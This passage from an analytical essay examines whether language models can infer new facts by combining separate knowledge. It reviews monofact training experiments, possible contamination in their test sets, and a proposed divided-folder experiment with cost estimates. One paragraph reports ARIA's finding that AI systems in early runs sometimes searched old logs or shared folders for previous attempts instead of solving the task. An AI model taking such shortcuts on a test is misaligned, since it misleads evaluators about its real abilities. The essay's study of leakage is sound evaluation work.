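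Uzunoglu and colleagues estimate the leakage by having a model answer each question 16 times and counting the wrong answers that occur only once, because aimless guesses rarely repeat. They acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, so nobody can yet calculate either bound for a real science. Both bounds also assume that the model never puts a frontier statement in the same range of probabilities as something it has seen, but a model that had confidently inferred a new fact might do so.

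### New materials and edits to DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether more monofacts lead to more discoveries by training models on sets with monofact rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (cutoff June 2024) and Google's gemma-3-12b-it (cutoff August 2024).

| | Materials | Regulatory DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Chemical elements, target properties, and the positions of the atoms without their names | A sequence of 200 bases and the desired change in its activity in three human cell lines |
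| Correct answer | The exact chemical formula | One edit, with the right type, position and new bases |
| What counts as a monofact | A combination of elements with only one training example | A sequence that shares at most 150 bases with any other |
| First training stage, at each rate | Three sets of 10,000 examples | Three sets of 20,000 examples |
| Second stage, with written reasoning | 4,000 examples | 4,000 examples |
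| Test questions | Formulas added to a database after November 2024 | Held-out examples from data published in October 2024 |

An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched the recorded one. Discoveries increased with the monofact rate in both sciences, for both models and after both stages, whether the models had one attempt or 16. For example, with 16 attempts, gpt-oss-20b found the right material at least once for 21.3% of the questions at a monofact rate of 0%, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%.

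The effect is smaller than the theory might suggest. With no monofacts, the model solved more than three quarters as many questions as it did with the maximum. Going from none to half the maximum added only 1.2 percentage points, hardly more than the measurement uncertainty.

The experiment also uses the word "monofact" loosely. FeO, Fe₂O₃ and Fe₃O₄ could each appear once in a training set, but Uzunoglu and colleagues would count none of them as a monofact because all three combine iron and oxygen. They varied how chemically diverse the examples were, which isn't quite what the Good–Turing estimate counts.

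A wider spread usually means more variety, so a control used 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements every time. Discoveries still increased as the monofact rate rose from 0% to 40%, so the number of combinations can't explain the increase. But the number of examples per combination also changed. At 0%, every combination had two examples, while at 40%, 4,000 combinations had one each and the other 1,000 had six each. The model may have benefited from seeing several materials made of the same elements, rather than from the combinations it saw only once.

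Repeating the training data weakened the effect. After three or five passes, calibration error rose with the monofact rate, but discoveries no longer did. The extra passes helped at low monofact rates, while a single pass was best at high ones. This is consistent with the floor, which falls as calibration error rises. More reasoning before each answer raised the scores, but the trend remained.

Monofacts in one science gave limited help with the other. When the second stage combined 4,000 materials examples with 4,000 DNA examples, models generally discovered more materials as the monofact rate of the DNA data rose, though the increase wasn't steady. Models trained only on DNA found far fewer materials, and the DNA monofact rate did not affect the number.

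Uzunoglu and colleagues also checked whether errors increase along with discoveries, and found that they did for held-out materials from the same database version as the training examples. For materials added later, 98% to 99% of the model's answers were new at every monofact rate, so a higher rate produced more discoveries and fewer errors. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that these later materials differ from the training data, and that their theory covers only questions from the same source as that data. The theory therefore doesn't cover the main materials result, which was meant to test it. The result is still encouraging for users, because it suggests that the right training data can make a model's new answers more accurate.

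Those answers were still mostly wrong. If the best model gave at least one correct answer among 16 attempts on 27.8% of questions, between 1.7% and 27.8% of its individual answers were correct. Exact matching somewhat understates the model's accuracy, because it counts a different material as wrong even if that material meets all the requirements.

### Could the models have known the answers?

The materials come from the Materials Project, an open database at Berkeley Lab. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume the models could not have seen formulas first listed there after the models' cutoffs. But a formula can be public long before this database lists it. Materials Project's *Database Versions* shows that most materials added between the two versions they used came from GNoME, a neural network from Google DeepMind that proposes new crystals. The project added 15,483 of these in December 2024 and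 apparently 30,000 in April 2025 (the entry reads "30,00"). A forum post by Ballmer, in *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*, gives a total of 45,608, which is consistent with that reading.

Most of the test formulas therefore probably came from GNoME. On 29 November 2023, Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced the public release of GNoME's 380,000 most stable structures, at least six months before either model's cutoff. The December 2024 update also restored 736 previously withdrawn materials to the Materials Project, so some of the "new" formulas may have been there before.

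These files are public, but the models may not have trained on them. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that, before the new training, both models predicted the structure files of test materials less well than those of training materials. That is some evidence against memorization, but a model could memorize a short formula and still fail to predict a long list of coordinates. Memorized formulas would have been available at every monofact rate, so they wouldn't by themselves produce the trend. Still, training on a wider range of chemistry might have made the models better at retrieving formulas they had already seen.

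If the models did not recall the formulas, they may have learned patterns in how GNoME generated candidates. Merchant and Cubuk report that one part of GNoME generated candidates with structures similar to those of known crystals. Berkeley Lab (2023) adds that researchers had trained GNoME on the Materials Project's data. A language model trained on the same database may predict such variations more easily than materials that chemists discovered in other ways.

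The prompt also included atomic positions, which nobody would know for an undiscovered material. Without them, the best score fell from 27.8% to 20.6%, although the gain from monofacts was about the same. With only the list of elements, the best score was 13.9%.

A preprint is a less serious problem for the DNA task. *Machine-guided design of synthetic cell type-specific cis-regulatory elements* (Gosai, Castro and colleagues, 2023) described the research in August 2023, before both cutoffs. But a model would need the measurements for a particular edit to recall an answer, and those are more likely to be in data files than in the text of a paper.

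Guessing may be a bigger problem. In the example Uzunoglu and colleagues print, the edit is at position 100 of 200. *Massively parallel characterization of adolescent idiopathic scoliosis risk variants* describes a different DNA library, in which the variant is always at position 101. If the edits in this experiment also have a fixed position, a model could learn it from the training examples. A substitution would then have only three possible bases, and 16 random guesses would include the right one more than 99% of the time. Scores on this task would be much more informative alongside the score of a program that guesses this way.

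Later knowledge could also have come from Claude Opus 5, the 2026 model that wrote the reasoning for the second stage. It wrote only about training examples and had no access to the web, but it might have drawn on facts from after the other models' cutoffs. This could have raised the later scores, but it can't explain the main trend, which was already present after the first stage, before the models had seen Claude's reasoning.

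Claude also knew each answer and was told to write as if it didn't. In one printed example, the charges don't add up for the formula it has to reach, so it changes the iron's assumed charge until they do. Such reasoning may still teach useful chemistry, but it doesn't show how anyone would find the formula without already knowing it.

### What "reliably" can mean

These experiments provide little evidence about learning from human answers. The Materials Project computes the properties of known and predicted materials (*Google DeepMind adds nearly 400,000 new compounds to open-access database*, 2023), and the DNA data are laboratory measurements from *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements*. Neither source contains chemists' guesses or biologists' statements that nobody knows the answer, so the training avoids the ideal-predictor objection without answering it.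 The experiments also did not compare the models with people or test whether a question needed several people's knowledge.

The theory is more useful for deciding what Cunningham could mean by "reliably". These bounds allow a model to be right every time when the answer follows from the record. On the frontier, even a perfect reasoner would be wrong as often as the evidence is misleading. Being right 95% of the time there means making 19 discoveries for each error, which is possible only for candidates that the record has almost settled.

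A model could become more reliable by answering fewer questions. Suppose a frontier has 1,000 candidates, of which 100 have a 90% chance of being true and 900 have a 10% chance. A model that proposes all of them would make, on average, 180 discoveries and 820 errors. If it proposes only the best 100, it would average 90 discoveries and 10 errors. It gives up half the discoveries, but the share of its proposals that are true rises from 18% to 90%.

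To do this, the model has to distinguish the good candidates from the rest, and calibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense doesn't ensure that it can. Calibration requires only that statements to which the model assigns the same probability have that probability on average, so a model that proposed all 1,000 candidates equally often could still be calibrated. The models tested on SciPredict couldn't identify which of their predictions were reliable. An outside check can sort the candidates instead, if one exists that is easy to run.

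## What experiment would test the claim properly?

No survey of experts can establish that a question is beyond every single person. Suppose 300 people, picked at random from a field of 10,000, all fail to answer it. If a share *p* of the field could answer, the chance of missing all of those people would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on *p* is therefore about 1%, so as many as 100 people in the field could still know the answer. To rule out even one such person with the same confidence, you would have to ask 9,500 of the 10,000.

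Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding in advance who knows what.

### Dividing the facts between two groups

An experiment could extend the villagers' well example to an invented district with 200 wells and 200 bridges. Group A gets a folder that pairs each well with a bridge of the same age. Group B gets a folder with the year each bridge opened. The test has one question per well, about the year it dates from. Answering each question takes one fact from each folder, and no two questions share a fact.

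The bridges opened in 20 different years, ten in each, so a guess is right 5% of the time. The experimenters should assign names and years at random, so that neither gives a clue to the other. Spreading the years evenly also prevents a model from scoring well by giving the most common answer, a shortcut that worked for some questions in Abreu and colleagues' invented world.

Members of each group then write about their folder in their own words, as letters, notices or local histories, without seeing the other group's work. Cunningham's claim is about human-written text, and people vary their wording and leave things out in ways that a program's templates don't.

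The folders could instead contain real unpublished facts, such as records from two archives that nobody has put online. That would be more natural, but a historian might have visited both archives, and a model might guess some answers from general knowledge. Invented facts are therefore safer for the main test, but real ones would make a good follow-up.

### Four matched models

The experimenters train four copies of the same network on the same ordinary text. The first copy gets neither group's writing, the second gets only A's, the third only B's, and the fourth both. The experimenters add text about an unrelated invented district where needed, so that all four copies train for the same length of time. Only the fourth copy should be able to date the wells.

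All four models also get the same worked examples about a practice district, where one writer knows both the wells and the bridges. Otherwise, a model might fail only because it had no examples of how to answer such a question. B's folder should also mention other things that date from a bridge's opening, such as an inn, because networks chain facts more easily if they have been trained to use them.

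The groups' writing should go into the model's original training rather than into a finished chatbot. Balesni and colleagues warn that an apparent limitation may arise because an experiment trains models differently from the way developers train large ones. They added their invented facts to models already tuned to follow instructions, so those models may also have learned from more than imitation before the experiment began.

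Before asking the models to date the wells, the experimenters should check that each model has learned its individual facts. The second model should be able to answer which bridge goes with each well, and the third should be able to answer when each bridge opened. If the fourth can't answer both questions, its failure to date the wells doesn't show whether it can make inferences.

The model that has read neither folder may refuse to answer and score zero, which would make the others look better than they are. *Connecting the Dots* reports this problem with untrained models and mostly uses a harder baseline, which is the probability that the trained model, when asked about one item, gives to the correct answer for another. With 19 functions to identify, a model that always names one of the 19 scores 1/19 on average. For the wells, the average would be 1/20. The experimenters could also compare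 the probabilities that each model gives to the 20 years, which works even if a model refuses to answer.

### An illustrative result

Suppose the fourth model dates 120 of the 200 wells correctly and each of the others dates 10. These numbers are invented, like all the results for the wells below. The fourth model's accuracy is 60%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07,

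or about 7 percentage points either way. For the other three, the interval runs from about 3% to 9%, so chance can't explain the difference.

To find out how much comes from having the two folders together, subtract what each contributes alone:

both − A only − B only + neither = 60 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 55 points.

If A's writing alone had raised accuracy to 30%, this figure would be only 30 points, and the experimenters would have to look for clues in A's texts.

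The margin of 7 points covers only variation from the choice of questions. Another training run with the same facts might give 45% or 75%, so the experimenters should repeat the whole procedure. For the city task in *Connecting the Dots*, the researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with different names for the cities, different wording and a different order of documents.

Detecting a weaker effect would require more wells. With 200 questions, a score of 8% is less than two standard errors above the 5% expected from guessing, so a model that could join only a few of the facts might look like one that was guessing.

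### Changing a premise

Success on the 200 wells doesn't show that the model uses the facts in the way they support the answer, which is one of the criteria for an inference. The experimenters therefore swap the years of 100 bridges with one another, change B's texts to match, and train the fourth model again from the same starting point. If the model infers, it should now give the new year for about 60 of the 100 affected wells, and its accuracy on the other 100 should stay about the same.

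This test can't distinguish inference from simple association. A model might link the well with the bridge, and the bridge with 1911, only because each pair appears together. It could then answer "1911" regardless of what A wrote about the well and the bridge, and its answer would still change with the bridge's year.

Similar-looking questions that have no answer would expose the habit. A's folder should include another 200 wells that merely stand beside a bridge, which is no evidence of their age. A model that understands the difference should give the bridge's year no more often than chance, while one that only follows associations might give it 60% of the time.

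Changing A's premise is useful too. If A's text says that a well is three years older than a bridge, and the bridge opened in 1911, the well dates from 1908. The model has to calculate that year because it doesn't appear in B's account of the bridge.

### Steps, rewards and confidence

Each model should answer every question twice, once immediately and once after writing out its steps. If the fourth model succeeds only with steps, it can answer pooled questions but didn't work out the answers during training.

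The experimenters should also compare imitation training alone with imitation followed by reinforcement. After testing the four models, they continue training a copy of each, with rewards for correct answers about the practice district and never about the test wells. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement on questions about fictional worlds taught models to combine facts, and that they then did better on questions about the real world, so the experimenters have to keep the two kinds of training apart. If the fourth model rose from 20% to 60% after reinforcement, imitation would have supplied the facts, but most of the skill in combining them would have come from the rewards. The other three models should stay near 5%. If they improved too, the rewards would have revealed information about the answers.

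Leaks are especially likely when models can use tools. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from ARIA, the British government's research and invention agency, describes tests in invented universes that check whether AI systems can infer new rules or only rework what they have seen. ARIA reports that in early runs, systems that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes looked through previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. On one of its two benchmarks, ARIA scores each system by the best of three runs in each world. That is a reasonable way to measure what a system can do, but a system that succeeds 30% of the time would score 66%, so a test of whether a model answers *reliably* should count every attempt.

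It should also score confidence. Let *c* be the probability that the model gives its answer, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of

(*c* − *y*)²,

and lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident scores 0.24. Suppose another model is also right 60% of the time, but is 95% confident on half the questions and right on 95% of those, and 25% confident on the rest and right on 25%. It scores about 0.12. Its users could ignore the doubtful half and rely on the other.

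### When people write that nobody knows

So far, neither group has written about the age of the wells. This makes the test too easy, because the ideal-predictor objection applies only when people have answered the question themselves. In a harder version, members of both groups also try the 200 questions, and the training text includes their guesses and their statements that nobody knows the answer.

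The experimenters then use the question "From what year does the well at Mill Lane date?" to elicit the kind of answer that people gave, and the unfinished sentence "The date carved inside the well at Mill Lane is" to elicit a record, as in Cunningham's prompt about Venus. If the objection is correct, accuracy should fall as the share of guesses rises, but less on the second prompt than on the first. Varying that share would also show how large it can get before the model stops answering accurately, which none of the experiments with invented facts has measured.

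### Comparing the model with people

Each group should take the test separately, without looking anything up. Its members can only guess, so they should be right about 5% of the time. Averaging the two groups' answers shouldn't help, because if each group's guesses are spread evenly over the possible answers, the average will be too.

The wells test whether a model can follow a link from one record to another. A second set of questions would test interpolation in the broad sense, using folders that contain numbers the model has to interpolate between, as in the example of the house that neither A nor B could price. Averaging matters more in these questions.

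Finally, people from the two groups should work in mixed pairs and share what they know. They ought to date nearly all the wells. If they manage only 70%, the texts may be unclear, which would make the model's 60% better than it looks. Their success would also show that the experiment only tests for answers a patient reader could find, since anyone with both folders can date a well in a minute.

### Reading the outcomes

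Some possible patterns are easy to interpret. The first four columns give the share of wells dated correctly. The fifth describes the fourth model's answers after B's years change, and the sixth shows how often that model gives the bridge's year for a well that is only nearby.

| Neither | A only | B only | Both | After the change | Look-alikes | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% new year | 5% | Inference |
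| 5% | 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% new year | 60% | Recombination by association |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% old year | 5% | Recall of answers in the shared text |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 60% | 60% old year | 5% | A's texts give the answers away |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% new year | 5% | The model doesn't join the facts |

Real results would probably be mixed. If the fourth model gave the bridge's year for 20% of the look-alikes, the same tendency might account for up to 20 of its 60 points on the real questions. Inference would be the best available explanation for the other 40.

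The result in the last row would count against the claim only for a model of that size and training. If the same model succeeded when it wrote out the steps, its difficulty would be in combining the facts in one pass, not in lacking them.

### What earlier experiments already contain

Researchers have built most of the parts of this test separately.

| Experiment | What it already has | What it lacks |
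|---|---|---|
| Abreu and colleagues | Facts divided between simulated experts, and questions that need two of them | Models trained without one expert's facts, changed premises, human writers |
| Balesni and colleagues | Invented facts in separate documents, answers with and without steps | Sources with different knowledge, models that lack one premise |
| *Connecting the Dots* | Conclusions that depend on many documents, repeated training runs | Evidence divided between groups |
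| Uzunoglu and colleagues | Matched training sets, real scientific data | Questions that need two groups' knowledge |

Abreu and colleagues' experiment is the closest, and the cheapest next step would be to repeat it with one expert's facts missing or changed.

### Testing against later discoveries

Researchers in literature-based discovery look for unnoticed connections between published findings, as Swanson did. They use a different method, *time-sliced* evaluation, in which they give a system only the literature from before a chosen date and check whether it predicts connections that people published afterwards. Uzunoglu and colleagues describe exact recovery of later results as the standard offline test of discovery.

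This method uses real knowledge and real discoveries, unlike a test set in an invented district. But restricting what a system can search doesn't restrict what its language model was trained on. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which presents a system for proposing research ideas, limits searches to papers from before January 2026 and uses later papers as targets. To check for leaks, its developers gave each of five models the titles of ten target papers, without the abstracts, and asked what the papers contained. With so small a sample, even if a model recognized none of its ten, up to 26% of the targets could have been in its training data, by the same calculation as for the 300 experts. *IdeaScientist* warns that its results don't prove that every target was unknown to the models.

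*InquiTree* (2026) compares AI agents on research problems from papers published before and after each model's cutoff date. The agents did worse on the later papers, which suggests that recall had helped them with the earlier ones. But the later problems might also have been harder, and the full test has only 30 papers. Some of the cutoff dates are estimates, and Luo and colleagues note that even the cutoffs developers report can differ from the effective ones.

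Training a new model for each date is cleaner. *SciTBERT* (2026) trains one for every year from 2013 to 2025, using papers, patents and web text that existed by the end of that year. These models could approximate the four-model design. Suppose one premise appeared in 2014, the other in 2017 and the conclusion in 2020. The 2013 model's training data would contain neither premise, the 2015 model's only the first and the 2018 model's both. The 2018 model should give the conclusion a much higher probability than the 2015 model does. Another discovery, whose premises appeared in the opposite order, could supply the missing case, a model trained on only the second premise.

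The comparison would be rougher than with the wells, because the 2018 model was also trained on three more years of other text. The SciTBERT models learn to fill in hidden words rather than to write answers, and each has its own vocabulary of tokens. Researchers would therefore have to compare how the models rank possible conclusions, not the models' internal states.

Time-slicing has two further limits that better models can't remove. It counts a correct connection as an error if nobody has published it yet. It also doesn't show whether someone had made the connection before it was published, since one scientist may have read both earlier papers and taken three years to write up the result.

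Levine and colleagues raise a more ambitious question, which they credit to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: could a model trained on text up to 1911 discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915? Success would be astonishing, but it wouldn't test pooling, because Einstein worked from physics he already knew. Their own model only learned to write very simple Python programs from examples in its prompt. In its best-known success, it changed a plus sign to a minus so that a program that shifted letters forward by five shifted them back instead.

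### What a full version would cost

A test using the wells doesn't need historical text, since nobody has ever written about them. This avoids much of the work of transcribing and cleaning old print. In tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on machine transcriptions of old print achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

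Two existing models give an idea of the computing cost, although both learned from old text. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. *GPT-1905*, a model trained on English text from before 1905, has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from about 40 billion tokens. If a modern chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, training it would cost about $1,600. TypewriterLM, the model with a 1913 cutoff, has 7.24 billion parameters, and Luo and colleagues trained it on about 140 billion tokens by going through their texts more than twice. On the same assumptions, that would cost nearly $13,000.

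The basic test needs six models, the original four and one for each changed premise. Five repetitions would take 30 runs and cost about $50,000 in total for the smaller size or $380,000 for the larger. The experimenters could save about three quarters of this by training one shared model for the first nine tenths of each repetition and splitting it into six for the last tenth.

Writing the passages would be another large expense. Counting the look-alikes, each group has 400 facts to describe. If each group writes 30 different passages per fact, that makes 24,000 passages in total. At three minutes a passage and $25 an hour, they would cost $30,000. Researchers' salaries, the reinforcement stage and the version with recorded ignorance would be extra.

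The smaller models might fail only because they are weak, so a larger model's failure would be more informative. Few people can afford to train a leading model four times, but a developer could run most of the test inside a single training run. It would invent 800 wells and assign them at random to four equal sets. The training text would include both premises for the first set, only A's for the second, only B's for the third and neither for the fourth. The developer could then compare the same model's performance across the four sets. If it was going to train the model anyway, its main added expense would be writing the text about the wells.
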